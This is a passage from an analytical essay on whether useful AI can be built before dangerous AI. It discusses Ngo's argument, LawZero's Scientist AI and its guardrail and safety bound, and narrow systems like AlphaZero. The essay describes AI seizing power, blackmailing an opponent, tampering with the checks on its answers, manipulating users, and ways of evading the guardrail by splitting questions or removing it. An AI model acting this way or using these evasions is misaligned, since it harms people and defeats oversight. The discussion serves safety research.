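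Since then, developers have also worked hard to remove this limit, because customers want models that can finish long jobs. In 2021 Ngo thought that most of the danger would come from AIs rewarded for achieving long-term goals in rich, realistic settings, and he expected such training to be a long way off. His reasons for expecting a low U(X) become weaker as developers use this training more.

### How much competence a catastrophe takes

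Commenters on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* paid less attention to D, the other side of the condition, and had opposite intuitions about it. Zack M. Davis thought that killing everyone should be easy, since people survive only within a narrow range of temperatures, pressures and diets. The alignment researcher Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, noted that gaining power is hard because other people try to stop you. Both can be right, since destroying something usually takes less skill than controlling it.

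D also changes with circumstances. It is lower if people let AIs run their power stations and higher if they watch their AIs closely. It is much lower if a person wants to cause the catastrophe. An AI with no strategic competence might design a deadly virus for somebody who supplies the strategy. Ngo himself said plenty of people would be willing to use narrow systems for things that could destroy the world. So even if U(X) is below D for an AI acting alone, the system may not count as a middle ground, because such a system has to be unable to produce catastrophic plans for anyone.

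### The outside route

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, made the most popular objection to Ngo's comment. A person told to win at chess, with no other concerns, would buy a copy of Stockfish, a program that plays better than any human, rather than spend years studying the game. If they had to beat the best programs too, they would start by acquiring money and computers. Mowshowitz expected a general AI to look for ways to win outside the game as well. The only reason chess programs don't is that their programmers can describe every legal move and give them no other options.

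Mowshowitz proposed asking whether it is easier for the AI to solve the problem directly, using safe methods and the resources it already has, or to seek power first. The direct route is easier when the problem is simple, but Mowshowitz thought seeking power first would be easier for nearly anything really worth doing.

Ngo agreed with almost all of this but said it didn't answer his question. A highly intelligent AI with a lot of agency would probably misbehave on almost any task, so we can learn very little from its behaviour about the first AI able to do a particular task. He gave a similar answer to Martin Randall, who imagined an AI looking for the most reliable way to beat a grandmaster. The AI tells its user to ask how the grandmaster's trip to Madrid went, and the grandmaster realises that the user knows about an affair and loses on purpose. Ngo granted that this AI would win more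 often, but replied that a system can play extremely well without blackmail, so training one to play that well needn't make it a blackmailer.

Mowshowitz's question still creates a difficulty for Ngo. The first system able to cure cancer will probably be only just able to, and a system that is struggling to find a cure directly has the most to gain from an indirect route, such as gaining power. At that point, people are protected because the system would also be bad at gaining power. But if it is merely mediocre at it, it may try anyway and do a lot of harm before it fails.

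#### Where the line falls

DaemonicSigil suspected that once a task is hard enough, any AI able to do it can also think of ways to betray the people who built it. Ngo asked why the danger should start at that level of difficulty rather than at half, twice or ten times that level. DaemonicSigil admitted that nobody knows, but suggested that making a billion dollars by selling a real product in a competitive industry should be hard enough. A special-purpose program might make that much on the stock market, but an AI selling a product would have to outwit its rivals, and it would then be close to realising that it could outwit people in general.

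DaemonicSigil added that an AI could realise this and still be too weak to win. That concession greatly strengthens Ngo's case, because D is the level at which an AI could succeed at betrayal, and thinking of it may require much less ability. It also implies an uncomfortable range of ability in which an AI is useful and has thought of turning on its users but would lose if it tried.

Ngo found Yudkowsky's line suspicious for a different reason. Einstein could do the tasks that Yudkowsky considered too dangerous for a limited AI, but most people can't. Einstein's brain had nearly the same design as everyone else's, so it would be odd if the limit of safe AI fell in the small gap between them. Yudkowsky replied that this would be expected, because humanity began doing science as soon as its cleverest members were barely able to, so only some people can do it. He thought an AI trained only on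 subjects like mathematics would probably be safe at the level of an unintelligent person, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

Neither of them could say where D is. This weakens the claim that no window exists, since someone who can't locate D can't show that every useful system is above it. But it is just as much a problem for a developer who wants to use the window, because they have to decide whether the next system will still be inside it.

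### Strange intelligence

A window is more likely if an AI's abilities are uneven, because a system could then be brilliant at science and poor at strategy. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give philosophical reasons to expect this. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. The number of possible goals and environments is huge, and there is no correct way to weigh them, so equally reasonable formulas might rank the same AI above or below a person.

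In their terms, typical human intelligence is "familiar" and AI is "strange", with a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Their example is programs that label pictures, which can mistake one object for another after changes too small for anyone to see. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and others suggest that such a program is responding consistently to real features of the picture that people can't perceive, although critics take its mistakes as proof that it understands nothing. The program does the same job as a person by different means, so it makes different mistakes.

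Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that an AI's excellent performance at one kind of task doesn't show that it has the other abilities a person that good would usually have. They expect AIs to continue to have an unfamiliar mix of abilities, without resembling people overall at any stage. This undermines an assumption that makes Ngo's ordering look unlikely, which is that an AI able to lead a research programme could also manage staff, win grants and see through a liar, as a person who leads one usually can.

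But we can't tell from their argument which abilities will come first. An AI could just as well be strangely good at persuasion and strangely bad at chemistry. They also hold that a silly mistake doesn't show that a system is generally incapable, so a developer who sees an AI bungle one negotiation can't conclude that it is bad at strategy.

Strategic competence includes several abilities, such as persuasion, hacking, making money and planning ahead. If different combinations of them could each lead to catastrophe, D is not a single number, and a safe system has to fall short on every route. Suppose there are ten routes, and the first AI to cure cancer has a 5% chance of being good enough for each. If one underlying ability decides all ten, the chance that the AI is good enough for at least one is 5%. If the ten are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. These numbers are invented,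 but they show that uneven abilities can weaken Ngo's case as well as support it. An AI with uneven abilities can more easily be good at science without being good at strategy, but it also has more ways to be unexpectedly good at strategy. We would have to measure how uneven AIs' abilities are.

### How long a window has to last

If the strategic competence of the leading systems rises by *r* points a year after the first one does X, the window lasts (D − U(X))/*r* years. Even a large gap is therefore of little use if progress is fast enough. If D is 100 and U(X) is 70, the window lasts three years when *r* is 10 and six months when *r* is 60.

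How long the window needs to last depends on what people use it for. An AI could design a cancer drug in an afternoon, and the trials could continue for years after the window closed, as long as something else prevented a catastrophe. Solving alignment within the window is much more demanding, because people would have to find a solution, check it and persuade every leading developer to adopt it before anyone built a system above D. In 2021 Yudkowsky estimated that, at best, only a few groups would have the most dangerous technology for three months to two years before it spread. That might be long enough to find a solution, but it is very little time to get rivals in several countries to agree on it. Ngo was more hopeful about agreement, partly because he expected the first useful systems to make governments take the danger seriously.

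The clearest evidence against Ngo would be an AI that learned to cure cancer and to overpower people at the same time, but that evidence would come too late to learn from. An earlier sign would be a series of systems that improved at strategy as fast as at research, despite being trained only for research. Another would be AIs often getting around problems they could have solved directly, for example by tampering with the program that checks their answers. If research ability increased greatly while strategic ability hardly changed, that would support him.

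Success in pure mathematics doesn't decide between Ngo and Yudkowsky, because both allow for it. Ngo guessed that solving the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't take a dangerous AI, and Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he could accept an AI proving it before the world ended. Yudkowsky didn't extend this to designing microscopic machines that protein-based factories could build, which he considered a different order of problem. An AI that could design such machines but was still hopeless at strategy would be much stronger evidence for Ngo's view than any number of proven theorems.

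## The case for systems that predict and propose but do not pursue goals

Ngo's argument depends on useful systems arriving before dangerous ones. Other researchers hope to build AI that stays safe however capable it becomes, because it has no goals. It would tell people what is probably true and what would happen if they tried something, and they would decide what to do.

### Tools, oracles and services

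Karnofsky's 2012 proposal for "tool AI" was an early version of this idea. His model was Google Maps, which works out and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. Yudkowsky replied that year that a Google Maps for every kind of problem would need four parts that nobody knew how to build: a grasp of what the user wants, a model of the world, a way to search for good plans without trying them all, and a way to explain the chosen plan. Explaining the plan is hard because, while a route has a length and a travel time, a plan for curing cancer has countless consequences, and a summary can mention only a few. Picking the ones a person would care about takes a good understanding of human values. Yudkowsky concluded that designing a tool AI would still require specialists in AI safety.

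An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways to confine a very capable oracle and question it safely. This is difficult because people have to read the oracle's answers, and an oracle with goals could choose answers for their effect on the reader.

Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a way around this in 2017, called a counterfactual oracle. After the oracle answers, a random process occasionally hides the answer from everyone. The oracle earns a reward only then, based on how well its answer matches what happens. Suppose it forecasts next month's flu cases and the process hides one forecast in a hundred. Frightening people into getting vaccinated can't improve the oracle's score, because only forecasts that nobody has read are scored. People can still read the other 99. The method works much less well for plans,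 because nobody can carry out a plan that nobody has read, so there is no result to score.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, described a broader alternative in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He pointed out that developers mostly build AI as separate services with bounded tasks, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, rather than as the single mind that people often picture doing everything. He also noted that developing new services can be one of these tasks. He called the result comprehensive AI services. Together, the services could do whatever a general agent could do, without a single agent in charge. In a hospital, one service might propose drugs and another might predict their side effects, and the staff would choose.

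Drexler also argued that advice can be excellent without being designed to win people over. Suppose an adviser can recommend one of two plans to a hospital's board. Plan A has a 90% chance of working if the board adopts it, but only a 30% chance of adoption. Plan B has a 60% chance of working if adopted and an 80% chance of adoption. An adviser rewarded for final results will recommend B, which has a 48% chance of being adopted and working (0.8 × 0.6), compared with 27% for A (0.3 × 0.9). It could increase its reward further by learning to manipulate the board. An adviser rewarded for how well plans work once the board adopts them will recommend A, and gains nothing by manipulating the board.

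So an oracle or an adviser may be safe or manipulative, depending on what its training rewards. Scientist AI is the most detailed attempt to design training that produces a safe one.

### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build an AI that explains the world without acting on it. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a largely promotional article. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues had already set out the plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes three uses for such an AI: helping scientists, checking the actions of other AIs, and helping people build more capable AIs safely.

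*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into intelligence, goals and affordances (the actions open to a system). LawZero wants as much intelligence as possible with few affordances and no goals. Under the paper's definition, a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A program that learns from scans to tell healthy tissue from cancer has no goal in this sense, but it acquires a preference if its programmers make the cancerous scans count double.

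In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formalized the plan with definitions and a theorem. Their design has four main steps.

#### Recording who said what

People write to persuade, to flatter and to get what they want, and a language model trained on their writing learns to do the same. Scientist AI would instead learn from text rewritten by an automatic process called contextualization, which turns almost every text into a record of what somebody said, with the source and date. For example, the false statement "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes the true statement "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth." Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven results would enter the data as plain facts.

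If somebody flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model trained on them would tend to repeat them. Fornasiere and colleagues expect a Scientist AI would instead learn more about the people who make the claim.

The 2026 paper specifies what contextualization has to achieve but gives no algorithm for it. The design also requires developers to train the system from scratch on the rewritten text rather than start from an existing language model.

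#### Estimating what is true

The central component is a predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the predictor returns 0.05.

Training pushes these probabilities towards what statisticians call the Bayesian posterior. Each possible explanation of the data starts with a probability, which is higher for simpler explanations. That probability then rises or falls according to how well the explanation accounts for the data. Suppose a new drug has a 10% chance of working, and three research groups then report that it works. Each group has an 80% chance of reporting this if the drug works and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The probability that the drug works is now

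(0.1 × 0.8³) / (0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.3³) ≈ 0.68

But if all three reports copy a single press release, they count as one report, and the probability is only about 0.23. The predictor can distinguish these cases only if its data show where each claim came from.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if the evidence and the starting probabilities alone determine its answers. An honest answer can still be wrong, for example when the data are poor.

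#### Proposing hidden causes

A second learned component, the explainer, generates possible explanations for a record. If the record is that a company called its drug effective, the explanations must include "the drug is effective". They might also include that the company hid its failed trials. The predictor gives each explanation a probability, and the system averages its answer over several sets of explanations. For a mathematical conjecture, the explainer might generate a proof sketch, which could justify much more confidence than a quick guess.

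People can read these suggestions, so a hidden agenda should be easier to spot. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network might still contain beliefs that never appear in words.

#### Withholding risky answers

Before the system releases an answer, ordinary code asks the predictor two more questions. How likely is a harm, H, that the designers have named if the system releases the answer, and how likely is H if it doesn't? The code withholds the answer if

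logit P(H | released) − logit P(H | withheld) ≥ α

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), and α is a threshold that the designers choose. This guardrail therefore measures by how much an answer multiplies the odds of harm. If the threshold is set at a doubling of the odds, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.3% but release one that raises it from 30% to 45%. Designers who worry about harms that are already likely would need a stricter threshold.

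The rule also assumes that saying nothing is the safe option. That is usually true for chemistry questions, but not when a doctor needs to know the correct dose in an emergency.

### Training that ignores consequences

A footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup accurately can predict that Brazil will lose, then play badly. LawZero uses this example to explain why rewarding accuracy alone is risky. A predictor that can influence the events it predicts can score well by making its predictions come true.

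LawZero's remedy is consequence-invariant training, in which nothing that happens because of an answer can affect the predictor's score. The developers fix the data in advance and score the predictor only on how well it explains that data. They can't use reinforcement learning that rewards the effects of answers, or compare several deployed versions and keep the one that led to the best results. They may add later events to the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations.

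The predictor still has to learn about consequences, including those of its own answers. It learns to answer questions like "if you announced a 60% chance of rain, how many people would carry umbrellas?", but it is not rewarded if more people carry them.

Bengio and colleagues define the property by relabelling possible futures. Let J(Q) be the training score of a predictor Q, and let σ be any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant only if

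J(Q) = J(σQ)

for every such σ. So if two futures were equally likely at the start, training can't favour a predictor because it brings about one of them.

They illustrate this with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The predictor announces the chance of a step up, and any chance it announces between 25% and 75% becomes the true one. A predictor could steer the number to 3 by announcing 75% whenever it is below 3 and 25% whenever it is above, and every announcement would be accurate. An invariant predictor has to treat up and down symmetrically, so the chance it gives for a step up at −2 must equal the chance it gives for a step down at 2. At 0 it has to announce 50%, so it can't steer towards 3. It can still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image, so the rule blocks many goals but not all.

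A network with random weights will break the symmetry by accident, so Bengio and colleagues require symmetry only of the training process. They admit that this requirement is hard to test from outside. It still supports Karnofsky's assumption that a tool would not display its results deceptively, because nothing in this training rewards deception.

A network could also develop a goal that nobody rewarded. To predict what people will do, it has to model their plans, and it might develop an internal general planner that pursues its own aims. Bengio and colleagues reply that serious harm would take many wrong answers about risk that all fit together, whereas training penalises wrong answers and random errors seldom fit together. They formalise this argument in a theorem.

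### The safety bound

The theorem calls a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, raises the odds of the named harm by more than a limit that the designers set. It states that, at any point in training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The predictors that a network with random weights could turn out to be can be sorted into narrow bands by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. Training changes these shares, and C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply the share in any band.

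The proof starts with the share of dangerous predictors in each band, which is at most R_shell before training. Training multiplies that share by at most C_bad, so afterward it is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall chance of getting a dangerous predictor is a weighted average of these shares, so it has the same bound.

Suppose R_shell is one in a billion. If C_bad is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is 100 million, the limit is one in ten. If C_bad is a billion or more, the theorem gives no protection. Even if dangerous predictors are extremely rare among random ones, the limit still depends on how strongly training favours them.

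Training is very good at finding rare networks, such as the tiny fraction of possible networks that can translate French. Comparing predictors within a band removes part of this effect, because they are all about equally accurate. But training may still tend to reach that accuracy through a different kind of network than chance would. If it often builds general planners and some of them have goals, C_bad could be enormous.

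Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because their training contains no signal that points towards harm. This removes the most obvious reason for a large C_bad, but training could still favour something that happens to be linked to danger. They say that neither C_bad nor R_shell can be computed directly in practice. Sampling won't help much either, since setting weights at random will never produce an accurate predictor. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors within a band. Finding many would disprove the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

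Their main reason for expecting a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many errors. They imagine a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users badly, it might have to wrongly approve 100 risky replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If each error has a one-in-100 chance and the errors are independent, the chance of making them all is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent. In practice they could share a cause. Suppose the predictor mistakes growing dependence on the chatbot for a sign of recovery. It would then approve nearly all the risky replies, and 10,000 errors would be about as likely as that one misunderstanding. If one predictor in 100 has this misunderstanding, R_shell is at least 1%, and the bound can't fall below 1% even if training makes the problem no worse. Bengio and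 colleagues reply that a systematic misunderstanding would clash with the rest of what the predictor has learned, so training would penalise it. That is plausible for a crude mistake about dependence, but much less certain for a subtle one.

The definition of a dangerous predictor is limited too, because it measures the probability of harm by the ideal answers that the data support. It therefore misses any hazard the data contain no evidence of.

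### Where the invention happens

The predictor only scores statements. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that it can't generate hypotheses or insightful questions. They leave that to a freer component, the generator, which has much the same role as the explainer in the 2026 paper. The generator is allowed to produce misleading or self-serving arguments because the predictor evaluates everything it proposes. The approach borrows from the theory of proofs, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier can make good use of advice from a powerful but untrusted source. Bengio and colleagues likewise put any agency needed for creative thought into the scaffold, where people can inspect the code.

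But a system that can score any statement can be made to write plans with very little extra code. The 2026 paper describes how to recover ordinary next-word prediction from the predictor by asking it about statements on how a text continues. Someone could use the same method to ask, "If a team wrote down a plan and it cured this cancer, was the first word 'Block'?" A simple loop could try every word in a 50,000-word vocabulary, keep the most likely one, and move on to the next position. A 50-word plan would take 2.5 million questions, far fewer than the roughly 10²³⁵ possible texts of that length. Reading the loop's code would not reveal which plans it would write, because the knowledge of what makes a plan work would come from the predictor.

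The plans might be poor, since the predictor would have to judge treatments unlike any in its data. But if it could judge them well, the loop would use those judgements to produce new treatments. The predictor could therefore supply most of what a planner needs, even though it isn't a planner itself.

Designing experiments works in a similar way. Suppose two theories of a disease explain the existing data equally well. A Scientist AI would give each a probability of 50% and stop there, because it has no drive to find out which is right. A scientist could ask it what each theory predicts for various experiments. If an experiment has a 90% chance of a positive result under the first theory and 10% under the second, it will yield about 0.53 bits of information on average, where one bit would settle which theory is right. An experiment with chances of 55% and 50% will yield only about 0.002 bits.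 A short program can make this comparison and recommend the better experiment. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that probabilities can guide experiments in this way without reinforcement learning.

One weakness of the comparison with proofs is that checking a plan may be as hard as making it. Checking a proof is mechanical and usually much easier than finding it, but checking that a plan for curing cancer is safe means forecasting how patients, companies and governments will respond. Even a predictor that is rarely wrong will approve some harmful plans if the generator proposes enough of them. If it wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, it will approve about 100 out of a million.

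The designers also have to define harm. Bengio and colleagues remark that a definition able to withstand heavy optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think theirs can be imperfect because they use it only in the guardrail and in their analysis of the system, so the predictor doesn't train against it. But a search for the most effective plan that the guardrail will accept does optimise against the definition. If, as Wentworth argues, most plans that work do so in ways people would hate, the search will tend to find plans that cause harms the designers left out.

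### When the honest answer is dangerous

An honest predictor would greatly help people who want to avoid harm. A hospital's staff could ask whether a treatment would damage the heart, whether patients would feel pressured to accept it, and whether it would still look like a good idea in ten years. The answers would not be slanted to make the treatment look better, which is an advantage over a system that both proposes a plan and argues for it.

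The same honesty is useful to someone who wants to cause harm. If a user asks which plan for an attack would work, a truthful answer is dangerous even though the predictor has no goals of its own, because the user can act on it.

LawZero's answer is the guardrail, which withholds a prediction when releasing it would carry too high a risk of harm. *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. The system then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause a harm its designers have specified, so it returns no prediction. If we assume, for illustration, that the chance of harm without the answer is 1%, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

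Fornasiere and colleagues propose two further limits for the public. Users could ask only about facts, and they couldn't ask how agents behave. The second limit would block questions such as what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug, as well as the question about a team's successful plan. But it would also prevent some useful research, because doctors often want to know what a better specialist would do.

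A patient user could try to get around the guardrail by splitting a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. Suppose the guardrail blocks only answers that at least double the odds of harm, and each of twelve answers multiplies those odds by 1.5. The guardrail would release all twelve, and together they would multiply the odds by about 130, raising a 0.1% chance of harm to more than 11%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that individually acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable risk. They suggest limiting the total risk across a series of answers, but leave the details to future work.

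The guardrail is also only code around the predictor. Anyone with a copy of the weights could leave it out and question the predictor directly. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore want access restricted and regulated, so the system's safety would depend partly on security and law.

LawZero acknowledges most of these gaps. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its announcement of the paper, explains that the argument covers only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or more capable agents built on top of the predictor. The paper also leaves out questions designed to fool the system, interactions between several predictors, and rigged data.

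Two of these exclusions affect whether Scientist AI would be a middle ground. One is misuse, because a predictor without a guardrail could give someone a plan for causing a catastrophe just by answering questions truthfully. The other is developers building agents on Scientist AI, which is likely because agents can do more of the work that customers want done.

### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero does not appear to have published any test of a trained Scientist AI predictor as of late 2026. The July 2026 paper contains no experiments. LawZero's *Research* page lists one experimental study, on existing language models. The researchers disturbed the models' internal activity while they processed a sentence, then asked them which sentence had been affected. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. This result is relevant to whether a model could notice that it is in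 training, but not to whether Scientist AI works.

Larger tests may follow. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale. According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AIs. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* also describes a guardrail for existing models as the immediate goal and a completely new model as a possible later step.

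If LawZero follows that order, its first product won't invent anything. Other companies' models will propose the new drugs and plans, and many will be agents trained by reinforcement learning. The guardrail could make them safer, but it would have to recognise dangerous plans from a system that may be better at making plans than the guardrail is at judging them.

Some of the claims behind the design are easier to test than the safety bound. The 2026 paper suggests asking a predictor about pairs of statements such as "this drug cures the disease" and "a specialist said that this drug cures the disease". Contextualization is working if the predictor's answers follow the evidence in the first case and what specialists tend to say in the second. Another test would be to take a popular medical belief that trials later disproved, give the predictor only the data from before those trials, and see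 whether it rates the belief as less likely than doctors did at the time.

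## The case for systems confined to one field

A Scientist AI would contain as much knowledge about poisons and people as about tumours, so its safety depends on a guardrail that blocks dangerous answers. A narrow system, whose developers confine its training, inputs or outputs to one field, might lack most of that knowledge. Scientist AI is still a plan, but narrow systems that outperform people already exist, and some have made discoveries.

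### Inventors that stay in their field

In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It started with the rules and no human games, and became stronger than any person. Its neural network identifies promising moves in a position and estimates who is winning. A search procedure then tries sequences of those moves, and the network learns from the results.

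Some of what AlphaZero learned was new to the best human players. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that contained information missing from human games. They kept the patterns they could teach to another AI, turned them into chess puzzles, and gave the puzzles to four top grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four got better at finding the moves it would choose. In one position where most players would capture with a rook, AlphaZero instead moved its queen to the back row to begin regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board.

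Four players is a small sample, but an idea that a grandmaster can still learn from is probably new in history. It is also hard to call AlphaZero an interpolator, because it had no human examples to vary. Schut and colleagues describe its plans as having instrumental goals, such as winning a particular piece or controlling more of the board. So AlphaZero does gather resources on the way to its goal, as we would expect from the argument about plans, but those resources are all within the game, such as bishops and squares.

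DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Measuring one shape in a laboratory could take a doctoral student years, and AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million. Drug designers use the shapes to see whether a protein has a spot where a drug could attach. AlphaFold applies one learned procedure to new sequences and doesn't plan, so it ranks below AlphaZero on the scale of novelty, although it has been far more useful.

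Neither system can plan outside its field, because its developers specified everything it deals with:

| | AlphaZero, playing chess | AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|
| What it represents | Positions on a board | Protein sequences and shapes |
| What it can output | A legal move | The position of each atom, with a confidence estimate |
| What training rewards | Winning, or at least drawing | Matching shapes that scientists have measured |

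AlphaZero's network has 4,672 possible outputs for chess, one for each of 73 kinds of move from each of 64 squares. None of them represents an action outside the game, such as drugging the opponent, and the network's inputs describe only the game. However long the search ran and however much computing power it used, it would still return a chess move. Most other safety measures get weaker as a system becomes more capable, but this restriction doesn't, as long as nobody changes the inputs and outputs.

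The source of the training signal also matters. AlphaZero trained only against itself, but a chess program that trained against people online could learn to play odd moves that unsettle them. It would then be exploiting human psychology without having any concept of a human.

### When confinement works

Garrett Baker, a commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, proposed a general test in 2022. By this test, people can use an AI safely if they meet either of two conditions:

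- They can state their goal completely in the world that the AI represents.
- They can verify, before acting on the AI's output, that it will have no disastrous consequences.

Baker added that an AI confined to a small world must also be unable to infer that a larger one exists. If a chess program worked out that its board was inside a computer that someone could switch off, it would have a reason to include that person in its plans.

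The first condition fails quickly in a larger world, where a general AI could win at chess by drugging or blackmailing its opponent. Baker doubted that penalising the AI for the time it spends thinking would prevent this. A small penalty leaves it time to add tricks of this kind to its plan, and a large one encourages it to save effort by handing the job to some other powerful system. There may be a safe level in between, but somebody would have to find it. Baker admitted to being almost certainly overconfident about all this, and the test is best treated as a way to sort tasks. Here is one attempt:

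| Task | Can people state the goal completely? | Can they check the output before use? | Does the task involve the wider world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at chess | Yes | Not needed | No |
| Prove a theorem | Yes | Yes, with a program | No |
| Predict a protein's shape | Yes | Yes, in a laboratory | Hardly |
| Design a molecule that blocks a protein | Mostly | Yes, but it takes years | A little |
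| Run a national cancer programme | No | No | Yes |

The row about designing a molecule is the important one for the hospital. Chemists can write a score that rises when a molecule attaches to the tumour's protein and falls when it attaches to others, but they can't write a score over atoms for whether the patient recovers and is glad of it, so that part of the job stays with people.

Checking is slow, since a candidate drug has to be tested in the laboratory, in animals and then in volunteers. But it is easier in one way than checking a general AI's work, because a narrow designer has no information about whether its molecules will be tested, so it can't deliberately design one that passes the tests and does harm later. The tests only have to catch accidents, which is what medical regulators have always designed them to do.

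Baker's requirement about the larger world is the hardest to verify, because a capable system may discover a concept that helps with its task even when nobody supplies it. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that many human chess concepts can be read from the network's internal activity, although the network was never trained on human games. This is harmless for AlphaZero, because the rules of chess can only lead it to concepts about chess. But medicine is about people, so a system that studies it closely enough may discover a good deal about them.

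### Proposals to build narrow systems instead

Several people want developers to concentrate on narrow systems, for different reasons. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, wants to avoid losing control of the technology. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023; current version March 2025) argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre wants the world to refuse to build such systems, partly by capping the computing power that goes into them.

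Many AI systems would still be permitted. In "Engineering the future", a chapter of the essay *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre considers systems with only one of the properties the least worrying. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, the Go-playing predecessor of AlphaZero, is highly capable. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but need much more careful management. Aguirre calls the permitted systems tools, and compares a tool to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but won't decide to attack its owner, and an uncontrolled AI to a pet tiger.

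Aguirre wants developers of any system that acts by itself to state the probability of a failure and justify that number, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. The most ambitious justification would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always switch the system off. Engineers can already prove such properties for short programs.

Aguirre also suggests combining narrow components into larger systems that are general and highly capable. This recovers much of the usefulness of general AI, but it brings back some of the danger. Such a system already has two of the three properties, and a scaffold that lets it run unattended would add the third, autonomy. Aguirre's safeguard is that people could monitor how the parts work together, so the system's safety would depend on how well they do that.

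#### How much would confinement cost?

Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer without general AI, and calls this "a real cost". He argues that humanity can wait until general AI is safe, and that almost everyone will still benefit. But cancer kills nearly 10 million people a year, and those who die during the wait won't benefit. How many more people would die because of the delay depends on how much a general AI would speed up medicine.

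Emilia Javorsky, a physician who directs the Future of Life Institute's Futures Program, thinks superintelligence would help cancer research much less than AI companies suggest. In *AI vs Cancer* (2026) and the Center for Humane Technology podcast interview *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026), Javorsky argues that the field is short of good data and workable incentives rather than intelligence. Cancer trials often have to follow patients for five or six years, and more than 90% of treatments that work in mice fail in people. By some estimates, medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and now doubles every 73 days, yet the number of new treatments reaching patients has stayed roughly flat.

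Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology that the AI now helping patients is mostly small models that scientists train on carefully prepared data. Some find breast cancer in scans, some predict whether a new compound will be toxic, and others design molecules. AlphaFold succeeded because scientists around the world had spent decades adding measured protein structures to the shared Protein Data Bank. Javorsky wants more money spent on data of that quality. One example is the UK Biobank, which has tracked the health of 500,000 people for about 20 years. By Javorsky's figures, companies are spending more than $540 billion on the race to superintelligence in 2026, about 75 times the budget of the US National Cancer Institute.

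Long trials strengthen the case for narrow tools. Suppose a new drug takes three years of research and seven years of trials. Narrow tools that tripled the speed of research would cut the total from ten years to eight. A general AI that made research ten times faster would cut the total to 7.3 years, only about eight months less than with the narrow tools.

But a general AI might also choose better drugs to test. If one candidate in ten works, researchers have to test ten, on average, to find one that does. If half work, they need to test only two. We can't judge from the growth in medical knowledge whether more intelligence would help with this, because having more papers doesn't make anyone better at choosing between drugs. Javorsky also expects AI to find early signs in the blood that a treatment is working, which would shorten trials, and a more capable system might find better signs.

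Narrow tools also depend on someone first turning a problem into a suitable question. Scientists had already recorded protein sequences alongside their shapes before AlphaFold learned to predict shape from sequence. Nobody has a similar record of how thousands of individual cancers developed over decades. The hard part of that kind of research may be deciding what to measure, which a system like AlphaFold can't do. The hospital would have excellent tools, but its staff would still have to devise the overall plan.

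#### Specialists as better performers

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue for specialized systems on the grounds that they perform better. If this is right, developers would choose narrow systems out of self-interest, and nobody would need to forbid general ones.

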